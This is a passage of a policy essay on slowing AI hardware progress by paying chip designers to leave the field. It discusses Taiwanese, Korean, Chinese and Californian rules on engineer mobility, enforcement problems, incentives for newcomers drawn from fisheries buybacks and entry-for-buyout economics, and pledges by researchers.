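Lo has worked for Intel since October 2025. Even if TSMC wins, the court can't undo the months he has already spent working for a competitor.

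### Chinese recruiters in Taiwan

Taiwan also restricts the companies that recruit engineers. Under Article 40-1 of its law on relations with mainland China, a Chinese company may not do business in Taiwan without permission and an approved branch or office. The restriction also covers companies in third countries in which the Chinese company has invested. Taiwan bans Chinese investment in chip design, so Chinese companies can't get approval for that work. The rule applies to the recruiter, and an engineer who accepts the job doesn't usually break it. Separate rules require some people who do government-funded work on core technologies to get permission before travelling to China, and since 2021 the labour ministry has told job agencies not to advertise chip jobs in China.

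Taiwan targeted 28 Chinese companies in two large operations in 2026. The first targeted 11 companies in March (Republic World, *Taiwan Targets 11 Chinese Tech Giants, Including Anker and SG Micro*). The second targeted 17 in the summer, and Taiwan announced those figures on 5 August (The Straits Times, *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent*).

| | March 2026 | 13 July to 4 August 2026 |
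|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies investigated | 11 | 17 |
| Places searched | 49 | 64 |
| People questioned | 90 | 114 |
| Agents involved | More than 185 | 330 |

Taiwan's Investigation Bureau has handled more than 100 such cases since it set up a task force in late 2020. Some concern industries other than chips. The March list included Anker, which makes phone chargers and portable batteries, and the August list included makers of batteries and carbon fibre.

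The companies hide in fairly simple ways. Some set up a firm that looks Taiwanese or foreign but is funded with Chinese money, which may pass through Hong Kong. Others secretly rent an office, or have a staffing agency employ the engineers on paper. Closing an office doesn't always end the recruitment. One display-chip company that the bureau investigated in 2025 opened another office and kept recruiting, according to UDN's *調查局偵辦17家中企 國科微列美軍事貿易黑名單涉來台挖角*.

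Some investigations lead to charges. *大陸半導體科技廠來台設點...還非法挖角 2高階主管遭起訴* (沈, 2026) reports that in August 2026 prosecutors indicted two senior managers at the Taiwanese operation of Circuit Fabology, an equipment maker on the March list. The penalties look mild compared with those for stealing secrets. Prosecutors asked for 18 months in prison for the local head of Lontium, a Chinese chip designer that had allegedly operated illegally in Taiwan for seven years. UDN's *陸半導體公司在台偷營運7年 年賺2億 在台負責人遭求刑* reports that he told investigators he earned NT$1.8 million to NT$2.5 million a year, and that prosecutors want to confiscate his pay for the whole period. Lontium's chairman, a US national, is wanted in Taiwan.

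### South Korea's sentences and injunctions

South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology gives its strongest protection to "national core technologies", which include advanced memory. Companies need government approval to export core technologies developed with public money, and must report exports of the others. Anyone who leaks a core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison. Since July 2025, the maximum fine has been 6.5 billion won (about $4.7 million), and prosecutors have only had to show that the person knew the technology would be used abroad, not that foreign use was the purpose of the leak.

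Another Korean law, passed in 2022, comes closer to a register of important engineers. A company with a designated strategic technology can name the specialists who have expertise in it and sign contracts with them that limit their moves to foreign competitors. If the company is concerned about a leak, it can ask the government for records of a specialist's trips in and out of the country.

Actual sentences vary widely. In February 2025, a Seoul court of first instance gave a former Samsung manager seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to CXMT. A few months earlier, another first-instance court had given 18 months to a former SK Hynix employee who, shortly before joining Huawei, printed some 3,000 pages of technical material, a method that monitoring for large downloads can easily miss.

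One Korean injunction involved a chip designer who had led SK Hynix's design work on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. He left in July 2022 with a two-year non-compete and joined the American company Micron. In August 2023, SK Hynix asked a Seoul court to stop him. The court agreed at the end of February 2024, when less than five months of the non-compete remained, and set a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed.

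The engineer was a senior specialist in a component that AI chips need. His former employer had a signed contract and a sympathetic court, but the employer still enforced only about a fifth of the agreed period.

### China's limits on travel

China has the most direct control, because it can stop people at the border. Its law on state secrets has long required people in classified posts to get approval before going abroad, and it restricts their travel and employment for a time after they leave those posts. The law presumably covers some chip engineers at state laboratories and companies.

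In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was imposing travel restrictions on AI researchers, executives and founders at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. New rules on outbound investment followed on 1 July. They restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, organising work or training there, or giving technical guidance across borders when this involves technology that China bars from export. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, an essay by Alexander Yen published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes both measures. The reported travel restrictions concern AI staff, and it isn't clear how many chip designers at private companies they cover, though Alibaba has a large chip design business.

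A travel limit does not stop an engineer from moving between Chinese companies, so it keeps designers available to China's AI chip programmes. It may also deter some of the people China wants to attract. Yen warns scientists that returning to China can mean losing the freedom to leave again. A designer in California who might have returned to Shanghai for a few years has to consider whether the move would be permanent.

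### California's ban, and paid waiting at DeepMind

Much of the American industry, by contrast, works under California law. The state has refused to enforce most non-competes since the nineteenth century, with exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, it has also treated them as void wherever the employee signed them, and has let workers sue employers who try to enforce them. An Nvidia engineer in Santa Clara can therefore join AMD immediately, provided that she doesn't take Nvidia's secrets with her. The Federal Trade Commission issued a nationwide ban on non-competes in 2024, but a Texas court struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

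California law could be a serious problem for paying designers to leave AI hardware, because it voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession. A promise to stay out of AI hardware seems very much like such a restraint. A programme might try to avoid this by requiring no promise and ending the payments if a designer went back. But in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), California's Supreme Court refused to let a company cut off a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor. A court might treat payments from a government or charity differently, but the programme would be much safer with a law that expressly allowed it.

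British courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable, and Google DeepMind already pays some staff in Britain not to work for rivals. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that paid non-competes of six months were common for people working on Google's Gemini models, and that some senior researchers had a full year. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

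DeepMind's arrangement resembles a short-term payout, made by an employer to protect itself. It shows that a company can identify the people whose knowledge matters, define competing work in terms they will sign, and pay them to stay out of the field for months. Enforcement is fairly easy because people would notice if a prominent researcher joined OpenAI. But the researchers were due to return to the same kind of work afterward, and some apparently resented the wait. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about their non-competes.

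Other countries require employers to pay former employees who are bound by non-competes. Taiwan limits non-competes for ordinary employees to two years, and the employer must pay at least half the person's former wage throughout. Chinese law also sets a two-year limit and requires monthly compensation.

If every AI chip company in the world used a one-year paid non-compete, the field would slow only a little. If designers left their employers at Nvidia's rate of 3.7% a year and each waited a year before starting the next job, about 900 of a hypothetical 25,000 would be waiting at any time. On the recent trend used earlier, three years of this would delay growth in computing power by a little over half a month. At $315,000 a person, the non-competes would cost about $280 million a year.

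At the chip industry's average 2023 turnover rate of 17.7%, the delay would be about 2.4 months. That is an upper limit, because far fewer people would change jobs if every change meant a year at home, and some people who leave retire or move to other fields anyway.

### Why the number of cases says little

Taiwan's hundred-odd cases show that its investigators have been busy. They don't show what fraction of moves Taiwan has prevented, which is:

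share prevented = moves prevented ÷ (moves prevented + moves that went ahead)

Nobody knows how many moves Taiwan prevented or how many went ahead. Suppose, generously, that each of 100 cases stopped one engineer from going to a Chinese employer. If another 100 engineers went anyway, Taiwan prevented half of the moves. If 3,000 went, it prevented about 3%. A total of 3,000 is conceivable, because Taiwan's Business Weekly estimated in 2019 that more than 3,000 of the island's chip engineers had already left for China, although most went before the task force existed and many moved legally.

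The number of cases also depends on how hard investigators look. The summer operation in 2026 used nearly 80% more agents than the one in March and investigated 55% more companies. Recruitment may have increased in those four months, or the larger team may have found more of the recruitment already under way. Similarly, a fall in cases could mean that recruiters had given up or that they had learned to hide.

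Many of the recruited engineers worked for the Chinese company without leaving Taiwan, so a case doesn't necessarily mean that an engineer was kept from moving. Closing the office ends that job but doesn't show where the engineers go next.

Cases often reach court years after the alleged conduct began. A front company for the Chinese chipmaker MacMic allegedly operated in Taipei for 16 years and recruited a team of engineers, according to UDN's *大陸宏微科技違法在台營運16年 耀迅董座夫婦遭起訴*. UDN's *離職前夕…前華亞科經理重製機密跳槽陸企 桃檢追晶圓廠外流技術* describes a manager who left the Taiwanese memory maker Inotera in November 2016 and immediately joined Yangtze Memory in China. Less than three months later, investigators searched and found thousands of files about Inotera's fabs, but he still worked at Yangtze Memory for five years and four months. Prosecutors now want to confiscate his salary, and some of his alleged accomplices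 are still wanted. The prosecution may deter others, but it came much too late to stop this transfer.

Researchers could measure prevention better by tracking engineers instead of legal cases. Patents and online career profiles show where many of them work. A study could compare how often Taiwanese chip engineers moved to China before and after 2020 with how often they moved to the United States, which the recruitment rules don't cover. The estimate would be rough, because China was spending heavily on chips in the same years, the American rule of 2022 took effect partway through, and engineers who feared prosecution might leave a Chinese job off their profiles. It would still be more informative than another count of raids.

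### What an agreement between countries would need

Existing laws stop Taiwanese engineers from helping China, or Korean engineers from helping Micron, but leave all of them free to design chips at home. To slow AI hardware everywhere, a diversion agreement would have to stop member countries from hiring one another's former designers for that work and from replacing their own.

Legal controls on engineers who cross borders would need a list of the people they cover. The simplest list would contain only those who had accepted a payout. They would have agreed to be on it, and the programme would already have their names and bank details. A compulsory list of every AI chip designer would be far larger and would need payroll data from companies unwilling to provide it. A country that stole this list could use it to recruit designers, so member countries would have good reason to keep their lists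 at home and answer only enquiries about named people.

Defining AI hardware work is harder. American export rules since 2023 offer a starting point. Like Epoch AI's figures, they multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, the level at which the strictest controls begin. That works for a finished product, but most designers work on parts of one. An engineer designing a memory connection may not know whether it will go into an accelerator or a network switch. Companies can also divide a powerful processor into several small chips that each fall below the threshold, so the American rules also consider performance relative to chip area. An agreement would probably need a performance threshold for whole products and a list of component work, such as fast links and high-bandwidth memory,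 that counts as AI hardware work whatever product it is for.

Members would then need to monitor compliance. Tax and payroll records show who employs an engineer but not what she works on. The suppliers of chip design software can see which companies use their tools, and Scher's draft treaty would already give inspectors a role there. Inspectors could also check at fabs, since an advanced design is useless until one of a handful of manufacturers accepts it. A fab could require customers to declare who worked on each design and keep the declarations for inspectors. But fabs receive the final design only at the end of the design process, so an inspector who found a false declaration might be two or three years late. Paying whistleblowers would probably catch more people earlier.

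Remote work defeats any control that depends on borders. A former Nvidia architect in Lisbon can review designs for a company in Dubai. The American rule on US persons at least has the right structure for this, because it applies to the person wherever the work happens. A payout contract could do the same by covering all AI hardware work, for anyone, anywhere. If the programme also held back half of a payout of $670,000 a year until the end of three years, a designer who went back near the end would forfeit about $1 million. That would deter many people, but an employer that badly wanted someone could make up the loss, as Nvidia's spending on Groq's engineers suggests. Brief advice by telephone would be almost impossible to detect.

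States that stay outside the agreement would weaken a worldwide slowdown only slightly, but they could greatly harm the members' own position. Suppose that 5,000 of 25,000 designers accept payouts, but 500 of them go to work in a country that hasn't joined and had 1,000 designers before. The world's AI chip workforce then shrinks by 18% instead of 20%, and the delay, based on the recent trend, falls from 3.1 months to about 2.8. The outside country's workforce, however, grows by half. Members would notice that growth much sooner than the shorter delay, and some would want to leave the agreement because of it.

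Export controls could reduce the temptation, because designers can do less in a country without access to advanced fabs and design software. If China stayed outside the agreement, however, it would still have its own fabs and a long record of recruiting abroad. An agreement without China might keep most of its effect on the total, but American and Taiwanese politicians seem unlikely to accept it.

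### The cost to engineers

These controls restrict the freedom of movement of people who have mostly done nothing wrong. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides that everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". It allows exceptions necessary for national security, so a short restriction on someone with military secrets might qualify. A general travel ban on chip designers would be much harder to justify. The Soviet Union refused exit visas to scientists on the grounds that they knew secrets, sometimes for many years after they had left the work that gave them access.

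Restrictions on changing jobs are milder, but they still cost engineers money. An engineer's best argument for a raise is often an offer from a competitor, and most such offers disappear if the engineer has to wait a year to start. Chip design also changes so quickly that someone who sits out for two or three years may return to a less senior job.

Enforcement can also fall on the wrong people. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies. MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that many cases concerned researchers' failure to disclose ties to China rather than spying. Prosecutors dropped several cases. Yen cites the initiative as counterproductive and mentions Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher who left the University of California for Beijing after his identity had drawn suspicion.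 Many American chip designers were born in China, India or Taiwan, and a register of people whose moves the government watches would reasonably worry them.

Yen argues that open societies should mainly compete for researchers with funding and good working conditions, rather than copy Beijing. Where the public has paid for someone's training, he would accept some limits, including cooling-off periods, repayment clauses and reports on later jobs. These limits are sensible for publicly funded researchers, but they would cover few designers at Nvidia, because the company paid for most of what they know about accelerators.

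A voluntary payout restricts engineers' freedom much less than any of the laws described here. A designer who dislikes the terms can refuse them, and one who changes her mind can give up the money and go back. This is true only if the penalty for returning is financial. If governments made it a crime to go back to AI hardware after taking a payout, someone who accepted one at 30 to help with a mortgage could be shut out of her profession at 40. A programme to slow the whole field could still work if some people returned, but governments worried about a rival will probably continue to prefer criminal law.

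## Whether payouts draw new people into chip design

Unlike a legal ban, a payout can make chip design a more attractive career. Students might choose the field because the chance of later being paid to leave raises their expected lifetime earnings. Employers might raise salaries to fill the vacated posts, which would attract people who have never heard of the programme. Other people might join only to collect the payout. The programme's rules can discourage this last group, but they don't affect the salaries that employers such as Nvidia offer.

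### How students respond to engineering pay

The enrolment elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of people entering a field when expected career pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, a 10% rise in expected pay brings in 20% more people. Nobody seems to have measured it for chip design, but there is good evidence that engineering students respond to money. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, fitted a model of supply and demand to American data and found enrolment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. They also concluded that students consider future demand to some extent. If so, a payout scheme could influence students years before they qualified for it.

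An older theory, the cobweb model, assumes that students choose degrees based only on current pay. High salaries this year lead many people to start engineering degrees. Four years later they graduate at the same time and salaries fall, so fewer people enrol, and after another four years employers are short of engineers again. A payout programme might set off a similar cycle, with a shortage of designers at first and a surplus later.

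Petroleum engineering shows how large the response can be. Many American petroleum engineers were retiring in the early 2000s just as oil prices rose, and starting salaries increased dramatically. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* reports that American universities produced four times as many petroleum engineering graduates in 2013 as in 2003. Nearly all the extra graduates were American students. This increase would imply an elasticity of 2 if starting pay had doubled relative to other careers, or 3.4 if it had risen by 50%. Both figures probably overstate the effect of pay, because there were also many more jobs.

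Growing interest in engineering doesn't always lead to more engineers. The share of American first-year students who intended to study it rose from 7.5% in 2007 to 13.8% in 2014, after the recession made people think harder about job prospects. But the share of graduates with engineering degrees did not rise nearly as much, according to ASEE Prism's *Early Interest in Engineering is Not Reflected in Degrees* (2019). Counting applications to chip design courses would therefore exaggerate how many designers a payout programme had attracted.

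Students care about income security as well as average pay. *Korea's STEM Talent Challenge*, by the American think tank ITIF, argues that top Korean students choose medicine over engineering because medicine offers strong returns while engineers face longer uncertainty about their income. A payout scheme would reduce that uncertainty. A student worried that AI tools will make chip designers redundant might find the field less risky if designers had a good chance of receiving a large payment for leaving it.

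### How employers would refill the posts

Companies that lose designers can't wait four years for new graduates. Kuehn and Salzman explain in an overview of the engineering labour market that a shortage can raise pay considerably in the short term, because engineering degrees take a long time and firms have few substitutes for engineers. The National Academies likewise describe a supply of scientists and engineers that barely responds at first but responds strongly over a longer period.

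Suppose employers have 25,000 designers, lose 1,000 of them, and try to replace them all within a year from related fields. If a 1% raise attracts only 0.5% more people in the short run, they have to raise pay by 8% to replace the 4% they lost. If enrolment rises by 2% for each 1% increase in pay, a lasting 8% raise would draw 16% more students into the field, even if none of them could ever claim a payout. In practice, the raise would shrink as the newcomers arrived.

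The same thing happens in fishing. *Buybacks in Fisheries*, from the commission that manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific (IATTC), points out that when a government buys out some boats, fewer owners share the profits, so those who remain earn more. The departure of some chip designers would not reduce demand for AI chips, so the remaining designers would be in a strong position to ask for more money.

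Immigration can make the response much faster. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) says that immigration can change the number of engineers within about a year if enough visas are available. Salaries then rise by less, because employers can recruit abroad instead of outbidding one another at home. But those recruits would add to AI hardware work only if they weren't already doing it in their own countries.

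### Joining in order to be bought out

Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that a company may enter a market in which it could never make a profit, because the company already there will pay to get rid of it. His textbook chapter *Entry* (1999) gives a worked example in which an established company has a market to itself. Each unit of capacity costs 10 to build, and each unit of output another 10 to make. A company that stays in the market also pays a fixed cost of 601. The price is 100 minus the number of units sold.

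1. The established company builds enough capacity to make 40 units.
2. A newcomer builds enough to make 30, at a cost of 300.
3. If they compete, each sells 30 units at a price of 40. After production and fixed costs, each has 299. The newcomer has lost 1 overall, so it would not enter merely to compete.
4. If the established company buys the newcomer, it can sell 45 units at a price of 55, which leaves it with 1,424. That is 826 more than the two companies would have had between them.
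5. They split the 826 equally. The newcomer receives 413 plus the 299 it would have earned by competing, or 712 in total. After subtracting the 300 it spent on capacity, it has made 412.

The established company would be better off if it could convince newcomers that it would never buy them. But once a newcomer has built its capacity, the established company keeps 712 if it buys and 299 if it competes, so nobody believes it would refuse to buy. A payout programme would have the same problem. It might say it won't pay people who join for the money, but once a good engineer is designing AI chips, paying her to stop slows the work just as much whatever her motive was.

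Rasmusen also found that buyouts attract fewer newcomers when there are many potential newcomers. Buying out one does little good if others are waiting, so the established company offers very little. Thousands of people could become chip designers, which would protect a programme that bargained with each one from attracting many newcomers. A programme that publishes a fixed payout loses this protection, because it has promised the same amount to everyone who qualifies.

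Such a payout could tempt even a well-paid outsider. Suppose a programmer who earns $374,000 a year takes a junior chip job at $182,500, works there for the two years needed to qualify, then claims $670,000 a year for three years and goes back to programming. She gives up $383,000 in salary to gain about $2 million. The plan is worth trying if she thinks she has more than a 19% chance of getting the payout.

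She would still need a chip company to hire her. Employers don't want to train people who plan to leave, and would probably try to screen them out. But they would also be short of staff, and a job that qualified people for a large payout would be easy to fill at a low salary. Nvidia could then benefit from the programme much as Russian weapons institutes benefited from American grants, which they used to recruit younger scientists.

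The drug industry offers a partial test. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) that buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with one they already sold, especially if they faced little competition. The researchers conservatively estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were made to stop the project. This shows that companies pay to end rival research, but it doesn't show that anyone founded a start-up to get such a payment.

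Phillips and Zhdanov (2013) offer more direct evidence in a study of how acquisitions affect research spending. They found that companies' research responds more strongly to demand when there are many acquisitions in their industry, and that the effect is larger for small companies. A founder who hopes to sell doesn't need to know whether the buyer will use the product or drop it. But most buyers want what they are buying, so the study is weaker evidence about a programme that pays people only to stop.

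### Fishing boats and poppy fields

Governments have often paid fishermen to give up boats or licences when a fleet was too big for the available fish. Munro and Sumaila (2002) describe a hypothetical fishery in *The impact of subsidies upon fisheries management and sustainability*. The government allows a total catch of 10,000 tonnes a year, which earns the fleet $5 million after running costs. Fifty boats could catch all of it, but anyone can buy a boat for $500,000, and people keep buying until there are 110 boats and no more profit to be made. Ten years later, the government pays to remove 60 of the boats, at $1.1 million each.

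A surprise buyback shrinks the fleet from 110 boats to 50. If people expect the buyback from the start, they buy boats partly to sell them to the government. At an interest rate of 10%, a promise of $1.1 million in ten years is worth about $425,000 today, or 85% of the price of a boat. Munro and Sumaila calculate that the fleet would then grow to 476 boats, although their inputs give about 471. The money wasted on unnecessary boats rises from $30 million to $213 million.

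Real fishermen can't predict policy that well, and Munro and Sumaila say their example is exaggerated. Still, the extra boats in it are at sea for ten years before the government buys any of them. Similarly, people who became chip designers in the hope of a future payout would design AI chips until it came, so a programme that politicians discussed for ten years and never introduced could speed up AI hardware.

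Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, conclude more generally that buybacks usually do harm if fishermen come to expect them. A buyback also reduces the risk of owning a boat, because owners know someone may bail them out. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a review of programmes in many countries, says this can encourage cautious investors to put more money into fishing. It also reports an anecdote from Norway, where boat owners had a preliminary plan to pay for a buyback themselves but dropped it once they learned the government would pay.

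Anyone can become a fisherman by buying a boat, unless the government limits entry. Chip designers need years of training and an employer, so payouts would draw new people into chip design more slowly than into fishing. Poppy growing would respond fastest of the three, since a farmer can plant more within a season.

In the spring of 2002, a British-led programme offered Afghan farmers a few hundred dollars for each jerib (a fifth of a hectare) of opium poppies they destroyed. Critics, including the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, later said the payments gave farmers a reason to plant more. United Nations surveys put the area planted with poppies at about 74,000 hectares in 2002, 80,000 in 2003 and 131,000 in 2004.

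These figures are weak evidence that the payments caused the growth. Farmers had sown most of the 2002 crop the previous autumn, before the offer, so 2003 was the first year in which the offer could have fully affected planting, and that crop was only 8% larger. Opium prices were also about ten times as high as before the Taliban banned poppies in 2000, which gave farmers enough reason to grow poppies without the payments. The payments may have encouraged some extra planting, but the Afghan case doesn't deserve its reputation as proof that paying people to stop an activity makes them do more of it.

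### How many leavers the newcomers would replace

The number of extra people who enter each year is:

extra entrants = normal entrants × percentage rise in expected career pay × enrolment elasticity

Suppose 1,000 designers a year take payouts and 2,000 people normally enter the field each year. If payouts raise expected career pay by 10%, and each 1% rise in expected pay increases entry by 2% (an elasticity of 2), then 2,000 × 10% × 2 = 400 extra people would enter each year, once they have finished training. They would replace 40% of the designers who leave. Replacing all of them would require an elasticity of 5.

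Training takes time, which lowers the replacement rate over the life of a programme. The table covers a ten-year programme in which 10,000 designers leave AI hardware work. The lag is the time from the start of payouts to the arrival of the first extra designers.

| Enrolment elasticity | Extra entrants a year after the lag | Share of all leavers replaced, one-year lag | Four-year lag | Six-year lag |
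|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| 1 | 200 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | 400 | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| 3 | 600 | 54% | 36% | 24% |

A one-year lag is realistic for immigrants and for engineers who move from phone or network chips. A four-year lag allows for a degree, and a six-year lag adds time for a master's or learning on the job. Even then, a new graduate can't do the work of a senior architect. If newcomers contribute half as much as the people they replace, all the percentages in the table halve.

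If the programme lasted three years and the lag were four, it would end before any of the extra students graduated. With an elasticity of 2, it would add 1,200 new designers over the following three years. A short programme could therefore slow AI hardware at first and speed it up later, especially if some of the designers who had left returned at the same time.

A generous programme could plausibly raise expected career pay by 10%. Suppose a designer expects to earn $315,000 a year for 30 years. After ten years, she accepts $670,000 a year to leave chip design for three years, earns another $200,000 a year in a different job, then returns at her old salary. If she discounts future income at 5% a year, this raises the value of her career pay by 19%. With 2,000 people entering the field each year and 1,000 taking payouts, a newcomer has roughly an even chance of getting one, so the expected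 gain is a little under 10%.

If the designer never returns and earns $200,000 a year for the rest of her career, the payout makes her career worth only 5% more. The expected gain for a newcomer is then about 2.5%, which attracts about 100 extra people a year instead of 400. Requiring people to leave for good would therefore attract far fewer newcomers. But it would also make existing designers less willing to accept, so the programme would have to pay them more, which would attract newcomers again.

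### Rules that might keep opportunists out

An obvious way to avoid drawing new people in is to pay only those who were already designing AI chips on a date before the programme was announced. A buyback of New England groundfish boats similarly required owners to show that at least 65% of their fishing revenue had come from certain species in three of the four years from 1991 to 1994, so nobody could qualify by buying a boat afterwards.

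Limiting payouts to designers who were in the field before a fixed date is the best single safeguard against people who join for the payout, but it doesn't stop employers from raising salaries to fill the empty posts. In a workforce of 25,000 where 2,000 people normally enter and leave each year, a 5% raise would bring in 200 extra people a year if entry rose 2% for every 1% rise in pay. The programme would also run out of people to pay, because after five years more than a third of designers would be too new to qualify. The organisers would then want to move the date, and people who expected this would have a reason to join now.

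A single offer would help only if people believed it would never be repeated. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends that fishing buybacks be one-off so that fishermen don't plan around them. But British Columbia has bought back fishing boats or salmon licences five times, and Texas has held 12 rounds for one shrimp fishery since 1996. Sellers who expect another round may hold out for a better price. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* suggests announcing that later sellers will receive less, but this would also work only if people believed it.

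Economists call this a time consistency problem. A government benefits from promising never to repeat an offer, and later benefits from breaking the promise. In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues concluded that giving each fisherman a fixed, tradable share of the catch would not fully solve the problem, and that the government might also need taxes. A comparable policy for chips would combine a tax with a limit on how many AI chip designers each company could employ. A government willing to do that might not need payouts. A private charity could make its promise more believable by spending all its money and closing down, but another donor could start a new programme.

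Paying more to people with longer careers would make a two-year stint unprofitable. It would also direct money to the designers who are hardest to replace. However, fishing buybacks have often attracted owners of old boats who would soon have retired anyway. Paying a 62-year-old chip architect to leave might remove three years of work from the field, while the same money spent on a 35-year-old might remove 25. A designer who was ready to quit might also stay another year if doing so raised the payout by $100,000.

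Secrecy could work for a small programme. The organisers might approach 50 specialists privately, and students could not plan around an offer they didn't know about. A programme for thousands of people could not be kept secret, because chip engineers already compare their pay online and employers would soon want to know why their staff were leaving. Rumours might then attract more people than accurate figures would. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* also concludes from British Columbia's experience that publishing information such as average bids is better, because sellers then waste less effort trying to outguess the buyer. Outsiders would also find a secret programme difficult to audit.

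Another possible rule would require people to repay the money if they return to AI hardware. In New England, several people who sold their boats used the money to buy new ones and went back to fishing. Washington State paid more for a salmon licence if the owner promised not to use the boat in the state's commercial salmon fishery for at least ten years. That promise covered the boat, so it would not have stopped the owner from buying another.

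A repayment rule for chip designers would have to apply to the person, but it would do little to deter opportunists. A programmer who took a chip job only to qualify for a payout would readily promise never to design another chip, while an architect who loves the work would find that promise much harder to accept. The rule is still worth having because it makes departures last longer, but it may leave the programme better at attracting people who never wanted to design chips than at removing committed designers.

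A cut-off date in the past, a single offer and a repayment rule would together give people little opportunity to enter the field for the payout. But companies could still get more work out of the designers who stay. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* warns that a buyback can achieve nothing if the remaining owners enlarge or upgrade their boats. Chip companies could do the equivalent by spending more on AI design tools.

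### Pledges and prestige

A pledge to stop work avoids many of these problems because it offers no money to newcomers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, outlines a pledge in which each signatory will stop working on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading AI company sign. The proposal leaves N and K open, and its provisional list of companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

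The condition is meant to protect researchers from having to act alone. A researcher who stops alone loses pay, may lose her job, and barely slows the field. Under the pledge, she risks nothing at work until enough others have joined, provided that her name stays secret. A website would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the companies, and would reveal the signatories only if the pledge took effect. The proposal was inspired by biologists who agreed to halt research on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

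The website would have to confirm where people worked without alerting their employers, and by its own account the proposal has no risk-free way to do this. Researchers in the United States on H-1B visas who lost their jobs could have as little as 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face punishment beyond dismissal. One reader objected that progress may depend more on resources than on researchers, and that companies a few months behind could catch up during a pause unless their staff took part.

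A version for chip designers would need signatures from designers at companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Huawei. If 5,000 of 25,000 designers stopped working for six months, growth in computing power would be delayed by about half a month on the recent trend. If they each earned $315,000 a year, they would lose nearly $790 million in total pay. A charity could replace the lost pay of those who needed it without attracting newcomers to the field, as long as nobody earned more by stopping than by working.

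Such a pledge seems unlikely to attract 5,000 designers. Many AI researchers have said publicly that they worry about what they are building, but chip designers have said much less. Many of them probably think of their work as making better processors. If only 50 senior people at each company signed, the direct delay would probably be small, but the public might pay attention to people who were prepared to lose money over their concerns.

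Prestige is another way to influence careers without large payments. Universities, professional societies and charities could offer awards and well-regarded fellowships to chip designers who moved into medical devices or AI safety. They could also try to make AI hardware a less admired career. Like a large payout, lower prestige would encourage designers to leave, but it would discourage students from entering rather than attract them. In the main example, payouts raise the number of entrants from 2,000 to 2,400 a year, so a loss of prestige would have to deter one in six of those 2,400 to cancel the increase.

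Making chip design less prestigious would be hard while Nvidia is one of the most admired companies in the world. The Korean example is also discouraging, because ITIF thinks students who choose medicine are responding rationally to what each career offers, with culture playing little part. Criticism might drive away the most conscientious designers first and leave the work to people who care less about its risks. Companies could also raise salaries to make up for lost prestige, and employers in countries where AI chips are a source of national pride might not need to.

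Awards and fellowships would at least be cheap to try. They would appeal most to people who already have doubts about their work, like Jacopo Pantaleoni, who left Nvidia without a payout. A programmer would gain little by spending two years in a chip job to qualify for a modest fellowship in medical electronics, so the organisers would not need elaborate rules to exclude people who took chip jobs for that purpose.
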